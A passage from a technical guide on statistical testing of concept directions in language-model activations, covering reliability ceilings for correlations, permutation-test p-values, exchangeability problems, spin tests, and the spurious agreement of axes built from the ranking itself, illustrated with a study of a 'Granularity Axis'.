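Here x is an item's score and y its rating. The reliability of x is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between items, Rₓ = var(x₀)/var(x), and likewise for y. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they add to the variances but not to the covariance, so

corr(x, y) = cov(x₀, y₀) / √(var(x₀)/Rₓ × var(y₀)/Rᵧ) = corr(x₀, y₀) × √(RₓRᵧ)

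The true correlation is at most 1, so the expected correlation is at most √(RₓRᵧ). If the scores have a reliability of 0.70 and the ratings 0.90, this ceiling is √0.63, or about 0.79. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.76. The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation and approximate for rho. In a small sample, the observed correlation can also exceed the ceiling by chance.

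Measurement noise can lower a correlation enough to mislead researchers. Csárdi, Franks and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Experimental Noise*, compared studies of yeast that measured how much messenger RNA and how much protein cells make from each gene. Pairs of RNA studies typically correlated at 0.62, and pairs of protein studies at 0.57. Even if RNA levels completely determined protein levels, the two would be expected to correlate at only √(0.62 × 0.57), or about 0.6. The typical published correlation was 0.54, and biologists had taken such figures to mean that RNA accounted for less than half of the variation in protein. After allowing for noise and missing data, Csárdi and colleagues estimated the true correlation at 0.93.

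The assumption of unrelated errors matters because an error shared by both measurements adds correlation between them, as Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) show in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*. For example, if people rated unfamiliar words as less pleasant, and those words also scored lower on the axis because they are rare in text, the observed correlation could be higher than the true one.

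### Estimating the two reliabilities

For human ratings, the analyst can split the raters at random into two halves, average each half and correlate the averages across items. Each half has only half the raters, so this correlation r understates the reliability of the full panel. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

R = 2r / (1 + r)

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) estimated the reliability of ratings for 235 abstract words, with about 30 raters per word. Splitting the raters at random 1,000 times gave 0.924. A calculation from the intraclass correlation, which compares the variance between words with the variance between raters of the same word, gave 0.941.

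Individual raters can disagree a good deal and still produce a usable average. In *SCRIBE* (2026), the intraclass correlation for single ratings was between 0.245 and 0.400 on three measures. Averaging eight raters brings the reliability to between 0.72 and 0.84, and the highest correlation a noise-free model could reach with the averaged ratings to between 0.85 and 0.92. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, extends this kind of ceiling to ratings that are noisier for some items than others, and notes that it can be checked because its square should match the correlation between two repeats of the rating study.

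A different benchmark is the correlation between each rater and the average of the others, which *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses to represent a typical person. An axis can beat that benchmark and still be below the ceiling, because one person's ratings reflect that person's quirks.

Analysts more often forget to check the reliability of the model's scores. They can split the texts for each item into halves, build the axis and scores from each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) instead compared ten variants of each image model and averaged the correlations over all 45 pairs. The number of texts needed depends on the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) built directions for 36 behaviours in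 Llama 2-7B-Chat. For most of them, a direction from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 (1 means the same direction). However, the 150 pairs were part of the 500. If the noise is independent across pairs, a similarity of 0.95 implies only about 0.86 between directions from two separate sets of 150.

The two halves should also differ in any condition the result is meant to hold across. In the yeast data, repeats within one study correlated at 0.97 for RNA and 0.93 for protein, far higher than the correlations between studies, because repeats share the biases of one laboratory and method. Two halves made up of stories from the same prompt would also share that prompt's biases, so it is better to split the stories by prompt wording.

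Robbani estimated the reliability of the model's distances by correlating those from two of the four prompt wordings with those from the other two, and got 0.72 to 0.94. For the survey, Robbani simulated two independent samples of respondents at the real sample sizes and got 0.985 to 0.994. These reliabilities limit the correlation between model and survey to a ceiling of 0.84 to 0.96, and the model's correlations were 39–74% of that ceiling. Robbani appears not to have applied the Spearman–Brown correction, which would raise the lowest ceiling to about 0.91 and make the model's percentages slightly lower.

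A ceiling is particularly useful when a correlation is low. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found almost no correlation between models in how irrelevant context changed their answers to the same questions. On one benchmark, a true correlation of 0.30 would still have measured at least 0.22 despite noise, so noise could not explain a result near zero.

Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling to estimate the true correlation is risky, because the ceiling is calculated from estimated reliabilities and their errors carry over into the result. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* reports corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72 in a simulation where the true correlation was 0.80. With few items or low reliabilities, it is safer to give the observed rho and the ceiling side by side.

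## The permutation test at a layer fixed beforehand

Six items can fall into nearly the right order by luck, and a permutation test measures how often this would happen. The version described here tests one axis at one layer chosen in advance. An analyst who has searched several layers for the best match needs a version that repeats the search after every shuffle.

### Shuffling the ranking

The procedure has five steps:

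1. Compute rho between the items' scores and the external ranking.
2. Keep the scores fixed and shuffle the ranks among the items.
3. Recompute rho with the shuffled ranks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Count how many shuffled rankings agree with the scores at least as well as the real one.

In the six-item example, the axis gives the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5 and rho is 0.886. Six items have 720 possible orders, few enough for a computer to check them all. Rho depends on the sum of the squared rank differences, which is 4 here. The perfect order has a sum of 0. Five orders swap one pair of neighbours and have a sum of 2. Six orders, including the observed one, swap two separate pairs of neighbours and have a sum of 4. So 12 of the 720 orders agree with the ranking at least as well as the observed one does, which gives a one-sided p of 0.017. Another 12 agree at least as closely with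 the reversed ranking, so the two-sided p is 24/720, or 0.033.

Half of those 12 orders have exactly the same rho as the observed one, and the p-value has to include them. Software that stores rho as a decimal can miss some of them through rounding. Comparing the sums of squared rank differences avoids this, since they are whole numbers when no ranks are tied.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, trace the method to Ronald Fisher, who assumed in 1935 that the statistician would go through every order. This is still practical for ten items, which have about 3.6 million orders. But 45 items have about 10⁵⁶, so the analyst has to sample orders at random. Sampling makes the p-value slightly uncertain. If the true value is 0.033, an estimate from 999 shuffles has a standard error of about 0.006, and one from 9,999 shuffles about 0.002.

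### Why p can never be zero

Suppose the analyst draws B random shuffles, and b of them agree with the scores at least as well as the real ranking does. The fraction b/B estimates p, but it is slightly too small on average to serve as a p-value, and it is zero whenever no shuffle does as well as the real ranking. A p-value of zero would mean that chance could not have produced the result, but a random shuffle can produce the real order.

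To derive the correct formula, Phipson and Smyth start from the unknown proportion of all possible orders that would agree at least as well, q. Given q, the count b follows a binomial distribution. If the null hypothesis is true and ties are negligible, q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging over q gives the probability of any particular count:

P(b) = ∫₀¹ C(B, b) q^b (1 − q)^(B−b) dq = 1/(B + 1)

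Here C(B, b) is the number of ways to choose b shuffles out of B. Every count from 0 to B is therefore equally likely, and the probability of a count of b or lower is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + B)

A more intuitive way to get the same result is to sort the real rho together with the B shuffled ones. If the ranking has no connection with the scores, the real rho is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the formal conditions and proofs, and explains that the 1s are unnecessary if the unshuffled order is included among the shuffles. In the six-item example, 11 of the other 719 orders do at least as well as the observed one, so the formula gives 12/720, as before.

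Using b/B instead can noticeably raise the false positive rate. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, the test rejects a true null hypothesis 9.5% of the time. With 1,000 shuffles the rate is 5.1%, which hardly matters for one test but can matter a great deal for many. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests would remove them, because multiplying zero by 30,000 still gives zero. With 1,000 shuffles at each of the 1,089 locations that Robbani searched, we would expect about one location to get a p-value of zero by chance.

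Random shuffles can repeat one another or reproduce the original order, in which case the formula gives a p-value that is slightly too large. In one of Phipson and Smyth's examples, there are 252 possible arrangements and none of 100 random draws matches the observed result. The formula gives 0.0099, while the exact value is 0.0080. This overestimate does not produce extra false positives. Using too few shuffles doesn't either, but it makes real effects harder to detect. With 99 shuffles, p cannot be lower than 0.01.

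### An axis with no right way up

Because PC1's sign is arbitrary, the test should use the absolute value of rho for both the real ranking and every shuffle. This gives the two-sided p of 0.033.

A common mistake is to flip the axis to fit the ranking and then run a one-sided test. This chooses the better of two directions for the real data but not for the shuffles, so the p-value is half what it should be, 0.017 instead of 0.033 in the example. If the axis had also swapped items 1 and 2, rho would be 0.829. The incorrect test would then give 21/720, or 0.029, and the correct one 42/720, or 0.058, so the mistake would bring the result under the usual threshold of 0.05.

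An anchor chosen in advance doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose the analyst decides to turn the axis so that item 6 scores above item 1. The same rule must apply in every shuffle, so the analyst turns the axis whenever the item now ranked 6 scores below the one now ranked 1. This turns round all 12 orders that closely match the reversed ranking, so they count as well and the total returns to 24. If the anchor is instead two words outside the ranking, the shuffles don't affect it, and a one-sided test is legitimate.

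### When there are too few items

Only two of the n! orders give a perfect match, one in each direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p is 2/n!. The table also gives the smallest absolute rho that reaches a two-sided p of 0.05, assuming no ties.

| Items | Possible orders | Smallest two-sided p | Absolute rho needed for p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.333 | impossible |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 | impossible |
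| 5 | 120 | 0.017 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.0028 | 0.886 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.00040 | 0.786 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.000050 | 0.738 |

The six-item example only just passes. Ties reduce the number of distinct rankings, which raises the smallest possible p-value. If the external ranking puts the six items on three levels of two, there are 90 ways to assign the levels, so even the best possible match has a two-sided p-value of 2/90, or 0.022.

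Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, ran a permutation test with fewer than five items. Kopteva repeatedly sampled posts from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and divided each sample into new, middle-aged and old posts. In 61% of 210 samples, the middle-aged posts were closer in meaning to the new ones than to the old ones. To see whether this was unusual, Kopteva rearranged the three age labels in every possible way. There are only six arrangements, so no p-value could be lower than 1/6, or 0.167, and Kopteva notes that the test could not reach 0.05. For this comparison the minimum was actually 2/6, because exchanging "new" and "old" turns 61% into 39%, which is just as far from half. The p-value was 0.33, which is that minimum, so the result could not reach 0.05 even though the real labels gave as lopsided a split as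 any of the six arrangements. More samples would not have lowered the minimum, because each rearrangement applied to all of them at once. Similarly, adding texts for each item makes the scores more precise but does not lower the smallest possible p-value.

Nine items are enough for a permutation test. In *RABBiT*, Moussa and Toneva (2026) trained a model to predict brain scans of people listening to speech, with one learned vector for each brain region. Starting from the primary auditory cortex, they repeatedly moved to the unvisited region whose vector was most similar to the current region's. They compared the order of their visits with a fixed ranking of nine regions, from early hearing to higher language processing. Rho was 0.950 in the left hemisphere and 0.917 in the right. They then tried all 362,880 ways of assigning the nine vectors to the regions, and found that 0.11% gave a rho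 at least as high in the left hemisphere and 0.36% in the right.

A one-sided test is reasonable here because the fixed starting point gives the walk a direction. Fixing the start also puts the first region in the right place every time, so the average rho over all assignments is 0.30 rather than zero. The permutation test accounts for this because every shuffle also keeps the first region in place. A standard table for nine items doesn't account for it, and would give a p-value of about 0.0002 for the left hemisphere instead of 0.0011.

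### What a small p-value rules out

The null hypothesis of the permutation test is that the scores and the ranking have no association of any kind. This is stricter than zero correlation, because two quantities can be related without either tending to rise with the other.

Suppose the six items run from very unpleasant to very pleasant, but the axis responds only to how strong an emotion is. It puts the two mildest items, 3 and 4, in the middle, items 2 and 5 on either side of them, and items 1 and 6 at the ends. A separate coin toss for each pair decides which item goes on which side. The average rho over the eight possible outcomes is zero, but in four of them rho is at least 0.943 in absolute value, giving a two-sided p of 0.017 or less. An axis with no information about pleasantness would therefore be mistaken for a pleasantness axis half the time. Rejecting the null hypothesis would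 be correct, since the scores do depend on the ranking, but it would not show that the axis measures pleasantness.

Yu and Hutson (2020), in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*, measured the size of this problem by simulating two variables that were related but had zero correlation. They used one-sided tests with a threshold of 0.05. In one simulation, half of the points followed a strong upward trend and the other half an equally strong downward one. The ordinary permutation test rejected the null hypothesis too often, 9.2% of the time with 10 points and 9.9% with 100. When the points were placed around a circle, it rejected too rarely, 1.2% of the time with 10 points and 0.2% with 200. More data did not bring either rate closer to 5%.

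These errors arise because the spread of rho depends on how the two variables are related, and shuffling destroys that relationship. With the two opposite trends, the real rho varies more than the shuffled ones, so it looks extreme too often. On the circle it varies less, so it looks extreme too rarely. To correct for this, Yu and Hutson adapt a method that DiCiccio and Romano developed for Pearson's correlation. They divide rho by an estimate of its relative spread:

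τ² = m₂₂ / (m₂₀ m₀₂)

Here m₂₂ is the average product of the two squared deviations from the mean rank, and m₂₀ and m₀₂ are the variances of the two sets of ranks. If large deviations in one variable tend to go with large deviations in the other, τ exceeds 1 and the correction reduces rho. If large deviations in one tend to go with small deviations in the other, as on the circle, τ is below 1 and the correction increases rho. The analyst recalculates τ for every shuffle. With this correction, rejection rates were between 4.5% and 5.8% in all their simulations, including those with only 10 points. But their p-value formula leaves out the added 1s, so the p-value can still be zero.

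Another test of the correction compared the activity of two genes in 18 samples from breast cancer patients. Rho was 0.41, with a p-value of 0.033 from the ordinary test and 0.081 from the corrected one. The full set of about 1,200 samples showed no sign of a positive correlation, which favours the corrected result, but one example can't establish how often the correction helps.

The problem can be much worse for Pearson's correlation. *Randomization Inference* (2024) warns that the false positive rate can approach 100% when the variables are uncorrelated but dependent, and that an analyst may also get the direction of the correlation wrong. Rank correlation is less affected because ranks have no extreme values. For a concept axis, it is useful to plot scores against ranks, since a fan or cross shape would suggest that the axis tracks intensity.

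### When shuffles are not equally likely

A permutation test also assumes exchangeability, meaning that every allowed shuffle would be equally likely if there were no real link. Concept items often violate this assumption because some resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the axis.

Suppose the six items are three pairs of near-synonyms: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. The model gives synonyms similar activations, so the two items in each pair will be next to each other on almost any axis. The pairs can come in six orders, and each pair can be either way round, which leaves 48 orders instead of 720. Seven of these agree with the ranking at least as well as the observed order does, and seven agree as closely with its reverse. The two-sided p is therefore 14/48, or 0.29, instead of 0.033. Shuffling all six items freely gives a much smaller p because most of the shuffled orders separate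 synonyms, and the model would hardly ever produce such orders.

The scores don't have to be fully independent. They all come from the same PCA, so changing one item's texts slightly changes every other item's score, but this does not by itself favour one order over another. Related items are a problem, because their scores tend to vary together. Phipson and Smyth raise the same concern about shuffling genes, which often vary together, and recommend shuffling the biological samples instead when there is a choice. An analyst testing a concept axis has to shuffle the items, because the ranking ranks items rather than individual texts.

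Observations close together in time cause a similar problem. Kopteva tested whether the distances between the three age groups of posts came in some orders more often than others. Treating all 106 samples from May as independent gave a p-value of 0.006. But the same posts could appear in successive samples, so Kopteva repeated the test on every fourth sample, and p rose to 0.085. Part of that rise comes from having only a quarter of the data, so the increase overstates the effect of the dependence.

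### Shuffling within groups

One remedy is to shuffle ranks only among items in the same group. Every shuffled ranking then keeps the differences between groups, so the test checks whether the axis also gets the order within each group right.

In the earlier example of ten emotion words, the axis separated the pleasant words from the unpleasant ones but did not order the words within either group, and rho was 0.76. Shuffling all ten words freely gives a two-sided p below 0.02. Shuffling the pleasant and unpleasant words separately gives 14,400 possible rankings, and about 53% of them agree with the axis at least as well as the real one. The first test shows that the axis has some connection with valence, but the second gives no evidence that it does more than separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones.

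*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check a ranking of how much harm wrong answers would cause. Language models judged the consequences of errors on thousands of questions, and 25 people judged 1,500 of the same questions. The two rankings had a rho of 0.71. They could have agreed because people and models both consider errors on some types of question, such as medical questions, more serious than errors on others, such as algebra exercises. Lei and colleagues therefore divided the questions into 38 groups, by source dataset and by whether they had an answer, and shuffled the models' scores only within each group. None of 9,999 shuffles reached 0.71, so the p-value was 1/10,000.

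People and models therefore agreed about individual questions as well as about types of question. The p-value does not measure how strongly they agreed within each group, because the rho of 0.71 still includes the differences between groups. The average rho over the shuffles would show how much those differences contribute on their own, and within-group correlations would measure the agreement within each group.

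Within-group shuffling needs several items in each group, because an item alone in its group never moves. It also discards any evidence that the axis puts the groups in the right order. If a researcher wants to know whether an axis separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, shuffling only within those two groups removes the effect under study.

### Relabelling whole groups

When the items in a group are nearly copies of one another, the group counts as one piece of evidence, so the analyst can relabel all its members together.

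In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) studied whether models' activations reveal how a piece of evidence bears on a causal claim. The evidence could favour the claim, challenge it, leave it unresolved or concern a different claim. They wrote 144 prompts, eight for each of 18 scenarios, and trained a linear classifier to predict the right label from the activations at the next-to-last layer, which they chose before looking at the test results. They tested the classifier on 49 pairs of new prompts. The prompts in each pair shared the same evidence but asked about different claims, and a pair counted as correct only if the classifier got both right. It succeeded on 21 pairs with each of two models and on 18 with a third.

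For each permutation, Kong and Li drew one random exchange of the four labels per scenario and applied it to all eight of that scenario's prompts. In one scenario, for example, every "favours" might become "challenges" and every "challenges" might become "unresolved". Prompts from the same scenario that shared a label therefore still shared one afterwards. Shuffling all 144 labels freely would have treated prompts from the same scenario as more independent than they were, because they share much of their wording. Kong and Li then refitted the classifier, as any method built from labels requires, and tested it on the unchanged pairs.

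For each of the three models, none of 1,000 relabellings did as well as the real labels, so all three p-values were 0.001, the smallest the test could give. The p-values therefore can't be used to tell which model has the strongest effect. The number of correctly classified pairs is more informative for that.

For a ranking, the equivalent is to shuffle whole groups of near-synonyms together, or to average each group into a single item before the analysis. Either way, the number of groups replaces the number of items in the table above. The six-item example would have only three groups and a minimum p of 0.33. Forty emotion words in four tight families also have too few independent units to reach 0.05, and adding more words to those families would not help.

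### Keeping neighbours alike

Some items have no clear groups but still resemble their neighbours. Suppose an analyst places the years 1900 to 1999 on an axis and compares their order with a ranking by average global temperature. Temperature rose over the century, so any axis that runs steadily from early years to late ones will match the ranking well, even if it tracks changes in spelling rather than temperature. Free shuffling will give a tiny p-value, because a random ranking of the hundred years almost never has a steady trend.

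Brain researchers often face this problem when they compare maps of the cortex. Nearby areas tend to be more similar than distant ones, as *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps* explains, so two smooth maps can correlate even if they are unrelated. According to *Cortical structural differences in major depressive disorder*, shuffling locations freely gives an "unrealistically unconservative" null distribution because it destroys this smoothness.

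The usual alternative is a spin test. *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization* uses one for a map of 400 areas. The researchers project the cortex onto a sphere, rotate the positions of the areas by a random amount and give each area the value of the nearest rotated one. They repeat this 1,000 times to get maps that are about as smooth as the original but no longer line up with the real anatomy. They compare the observed correlation with the correlations from these maps.

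Studies differ in the details of the rotation. If several areas take their value from the same rotated neighbour, some values are repeated and others are lost. *Integrating brainstem and cortical functional architectures* reports reassigning the values with the Hungarian algorithm, which matches two sets one to one. The study used 10,000 rotations and added 1 to both counts, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001.

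*Intrinsic timescale develops hierarchically from sensorimotor to association cortex in youth* applies the spin test to a problem much like testing a concept axis. It uses Spearman's rho to compare the effects of age across the cortex with an established ordering of brain areas, from those that handle sensation and movement to those that combine information. The two-sided p-value comes from 10,000 rotated maps. The nine-region walk by Moussa and Toneva did not control for physical closeness in this way. Several regions that are consecutive in their ranking, such as the primary auditory cortex and the belt around it, are also physical neighbours. Their test shows that the vectors are connected with the regions, but that connection could partly reflect this closeness.

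A spin test needs items that lie on a sphere, and most concepts have no such layout. *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes* used two alternatives alongside spin tests, and used them instead of spin tests for animal brains without a spherical projection. Moran spectral randomization breaks a map down into smooth patterns and recombines them at random while preserving the map's overall smoothness. A method by Burt and colleagues shuffles the map, then smooths and rescales it until nearby areas are about as similar as in the original.

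Both alternatives need only a table of how close the items are to each other, so an analyst could adapt them to emotion words by using human ratings of the words' similarity. The p-value would then depend on that table, which the analyst would have to fix in advance along with the ranking. These methods also work best with many items. For the twelve months, the natural equivalent of the spin test is to rotate the calendar, but there are only twelve rotations, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 0.083.

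## Axes built with the help of the ranking

The permutation tests described so far shuffle the ranking and leave the scores alone. This works for PC1, which does not depend on the ranking. But analysts often use the ranking to build the axis itself. The simplest way is to average the item vectors at the top of the ranking, average those at the bottom, and take the difference:

g = x̄(top) − x̄(bottom)

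Another way is to train a linear probe, which finds the direction whose scores best predict the labels. Both methods can find a concept that accounts for too little of the variance to show up on PC1. But the resulting axis will agree with the ranking to some extent even if the activations contain nothing relevant.

### Agreement from pure noise

Suppose the item vectors are pure noise. Each is a list of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the analyst puts m items in each end group. In every dimension, the difference between the two group averages has a variance of 1/m + 1/m, so the length of the axis is

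‖g‖ ≈ √(2d/m)

Now take an item x from the top group. It is one of the m items in the top average, so g contains a copy of x divided by m. The product of x with its own copy is ‖x‖²/m, or about d/m, while its products with the other items average zero. Dividing by the length of g gives the item's average score:

(d/m) / √(2d/m) = √(d/(2m))

Items in the bottom group average the negative of this amount, and items outside both groups average zero. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 1.

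In the study of social roles by Qin and colleagues, the axis is the average of levels 4 and 5 minus the average of levels 1 and 2. With 15 roles on each level, m is 30. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, each end group would then sit √(4,096/60), or about 8.3, standard deviations from the middle. The three groups would not overlap, so the bottom group would take places 1 to 30, level 3 places 31 to 45, and the top group places 46 to 75. Inside each end group the order would be random. The ranks of the levels have a variance of 450, the ranks of the scores have a variance of 468.7, and their average covariance is 405, so

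ρ = 405 / √(450 × 468.7) = 0.88

The random order within the end groups changes the rank correlation by only about 0.015 from one set of noise to the next. Pearson's correlation would be about 0.94.

Shuffling the levels while keeping the finished axis would not detect the problem. With 75 items, the shuffled rhos have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a rho of 0.88 is more than seven standard deviations above zero, and the test would give the smallest possible p-value nearly every time. That p-value would be correct for scores fixed in advance, but these scores depend on the levels.

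Wei, Lee and colleagues demonstrate the effect in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) with two samples of 50 points each, drawn from the same normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions. A linear classifier trained to tell the samples apart found a direction on which they looked cleanly separated. If the direction were instead the difference between the two sample averages, the formula above would put the samples about 6.3 standard deviations apart. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) explains that when dimensions far outnumber samples, the distance between two groups mostly reflects error added up over the dimensions.

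Collecting more texts does not necessarily help, because noise in this derivation means anything particular to one item and unrelated to the ranking. Averaging more answers does not remove a church pastor's references to God or a transit director's references to buses.

### How much agreement to expect from real activations

Real item vectors vary mostly along a few directions, which usually makes the artefact much smaller. Its typical size depends on the participation ratio, PR, of the n item vectors. If the analyst shuffles the groups and rebuilds the axis, the correlation between the new scores and the new groups (coded 1, 0 and −1) is roughly

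r ≈ Σₖ λₖ / √((n − 1) Σₖ λₖ²) = √(PR/(n − 1))

Seventy-five noise vectors with 4,096 dimensions have a participation ratio of about 73, so r is 0.99. The 75 role vectors in Qwen3-8B have a participation ratio of about 3.4, so r is 0.21, and rho with five shuffled levels would be about 0.2 instead of 0.88. In Llama-3.1-70B the participation ratio is 8.6, so rho would be about 0.3.

These are only typical values, and a single rebuilt axis can do much better or worse. Calculating a p-value requires measuring the whole range.

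### Rebuilding the axis in every shuffle

To measure how much agreement the method produces without a real link between the item vectors and the levels, the analyst shuffles the levels among the items and forms new end groups from them. The analyst then computes a new axis, scores every item on it and computes rho between the new scores and the shuffled levels. These steps are repeated thousands of times. The model doesn't have to run again, since the item vectors stay the same. Because each axis points from its own bottom group to its own top group, its sign is no longer arbitrary and a one-sided test is appropriate.

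The permutation test must compare the new scores with the shuffled levels. Comparing them with the original levels would instead test whether an axis between randomly chosen groups also puts the items in the original order.

Wei and colleagues retrained their classifier on 100 shuffles of the two noise samples. The shuffled groups were just as well separated as the real ones, so the test correctly found no difference. In another simulation, the two groups had the same average but one had more extreme values. The difference between the average scores was not unusually large, but a t-statistic, which divides that difference by the spread of the scores, gave a small p-value. Both results were correct, because the groups differed, though not in their averages. For an analyst interested in the averages, the plain difference with equal-sized groups is safer, because Wei and colleagues prove that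 it gives a valid test for normally distributed data even when one group varies more than the other.

The same approach works for comparing two axes. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) fits a separate direction to emotion ratings of words in each of two languages and measures the cosine between the two directions. In every shuffle, it reassigns the ratings among the words of each language and refits both directions.

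Some methods use labels that don't affect the axis. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from pairs of sentences, one true and one false, and takes the difference dᵢ between the activations of each pair. The axis is the leading direction of Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ. Swapping the labels within a pair changes dᵢ to −dᵢ, which leaves the sum unchanged, so every such shuffle gives the same axis. The labels determine only which end of the axis means "true" and how the researchers score the test sentences.

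### Scoring items the axis never used

The alternative is to build the axis from some of the items and compute rho on the rest. The held-out items were not used to build g, so g does not contain the copy of x that created the artefact. An ordinary shuffle of the held-out items is then a fair test if the usual exchangeability conditions hold.

This reduces statistical power because fewer items are available for each step. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, analysed a classifier trained on half the data and tested on the other half. For normal data with a known covariance, they found that this method detects a difference at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. When the signal is weak and there are many dimensions, their formulas imply that it needs about 2.5 times as many samples as the best possible test.

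When there are few items, analysts often use cross-validation instead, rotating which items they hold out. The resulting scores depend on one another because the training sets overlap, so the permutation test has to repeat the whole rotation for each shuffle. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) does this for a classifier on language-model activations, recomputing its cross-validated accuracy after shuffling the labels.

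If the analyst holds out only prompts and tests the same items, part of the built-in agreement remains, because the pastor still talks about God in both halves of the data.

Leaving out a middle group is not enough either. Qin and colleagues point out that level 3, which they did not use to build their axis, falls between the lower and upper levels. In the pure-noise example it would fall there every time, because the two end groups move to either side of it.

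### The Granularity Axis

Qin and colleagues named their direction the Granularity Axis. They averaged each model's 90,000 answers to 240 questions into 75 role vectors. These are the main results at layer 18:

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rho with the five levels | 0.947 | 0.946 |
| Pearson's correlation with the levels | 0.941 | 0.937 |
| Cosine between the axis and PC1 | 0.972 | 0.960 |
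| PC1's share of the variance | 52.6% | 42.5% |

The Pearson correlations are almost exactly what noise in 4,096 dimensions would give. But the rhos are higher than the 0.88 expected from noise, and both they and the cosines with PC1 suggest that the axis is not an artefact.

The ranking is fairly reliable. Agreement among the five blinded raters was 0.961 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and all five gave the same level for 73% of the roles. Qin and colleagues also tried 26,244 combinations of plausible levels for ten borderline roles, and the lowest rho was 0.91 in Qwen and 0.89 in Llama.

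Four permutation tests used 20,000 shuffles each. The first shuffled the levels of all 75 roles and rebuilt the axis. The second left out the roles at level 3 and shuffled which of the other 60 were "micro" and which "macro". The third drew 30 roles at random for one end and 30 for the other, ignoring the levels. The fourth kept the original scores and shuffled only the levels. The table gives the p-values, with Qwen first and Llama second.

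| What they randomised | Cosine with PC1 | Rho |
|---|---|---|
| All levels, axis rebuilt | 0.0011 / 0.0007 | 0.131 / 0.071 |
| Micro and macro labels, axis rebuilt | 0.0026 / 0.0016 | 0.154 / 0.090 |
| Random end groups | 0.0014 / 0.0011 | 0.132 / 0.072 |
| Levels only, original scores kept | not applicable | 0.00005 / 0.00005 |

The cosine results are good evidence that PC1 is related to the levels. PC1 accounts for so much of the variance that even a random split of the roles would typically give a cosine of about 0.6 with it in Qwen, but a random split would rarely give one as high as 0.972.

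The p-values for rho are harder to interpret. The p-value of 0.00005 comes from testing a finished axis without rebuilding it for each shuffle, so an axis built from pure noise in 4,096 dimensions would give one just as small. The p-values from rebuilt axes are all above 0.05, and Qin and colleagues describe the evidence from those tests as weaker. They don't report the rhos for the shuffles or state which levels they compared the rebuilt axes with.

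Judging by the numbers, they probably used the original levels. The test with random end groups can only use the original levels, because random end groups don't have five levels of their own, and its p-values are nearly the same as those from shuffling all the levels. If they had compared with the shuffled levels, rho would typically have been about 0.2, and practically no shuffle would have reached 0.947.

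On this reading, the p-value of 0.131 means that about 13% of random splits produce an axis that orders the roles by level at least as well as the real one. This weakens the result less than it might seem to, because random axes score the roles much as PC1 does. In Qwen, an axis from a random split typically has a cosine of only 0.6 with PC1, but its scores correlate with PC1's at about 0.9 because the rest of the axis is spread over directions along which the roles barely differ. If PC1 follows the levels, many random axes will too. For a different kind of experiment, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between shuffling labels to see what the fitting method produces without the true labels and drawing random directions that match the covariance of the activations.

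### What the ordering rests on

The best evidence for the ordering comes from PC1, which Qin and colleagues computed without using the levels. They don't report its rho, but their other figures limit how low the agreement could be. The Granularity Axis has 50.2% of the variance in Qwen, so the correlation between its scores and PC1's is

0.972 × √(52.57/50.23) = 0.994

The Granularity Axis has a Pearson correlation of 0.941 with the levels, so PC1's correlation with them must be at least 0.90. Shuffling the levels against PC1's scores would be a fair test, and with 75 roles a correlation of 0.90 would almost never occur by chance.

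The order within the end groups is also informative, because the axis was built without distinguishing level 1 from level 2 or level 4 from level 5. In Qwen, the average scores for levels 1 to 5 were 0.5, 11.1, 17.3, 22.6 and 23.3. The gap between levels 1 and 2 is almost half of the range, and noise would not produce it systematically. The gap between levels 4 and 5 is only 0.6, and every test of it gave a p-value above 0.3. The results therefore support an order from individuals through groups and organisations to institutions, but do not show that the axis separates institutions from national and global actors. An axis that ordered the lower levels perfectly and mixed levels 4 and 5 at random would still have an average rho of 0.93.

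Holding out roles gave a rho of 0.934 in both models, although in Qwen the average score did not rise at every level. Holding out prompts or questions gave a rho between 0.940 and 0.949, but those splits used the same roles to build the axis and to test it.

Qin and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with eight domains, such as housing and transportation. They described an actor at each of the five levels in every domain, built the axis from seven domains and scored the eighth. Depending on where in the text they took the activations, rho was between 0.925 and 0.987 in Qwen and between 0.887 and 1.000 in Llama. They calculated these figures from only five averages per domain. The descriptions also followed one template, so a "national authority" set policy "across the country" in every domain. The eighth domain therefore marked each level with the same wording as the descriptions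 used to build the axis.

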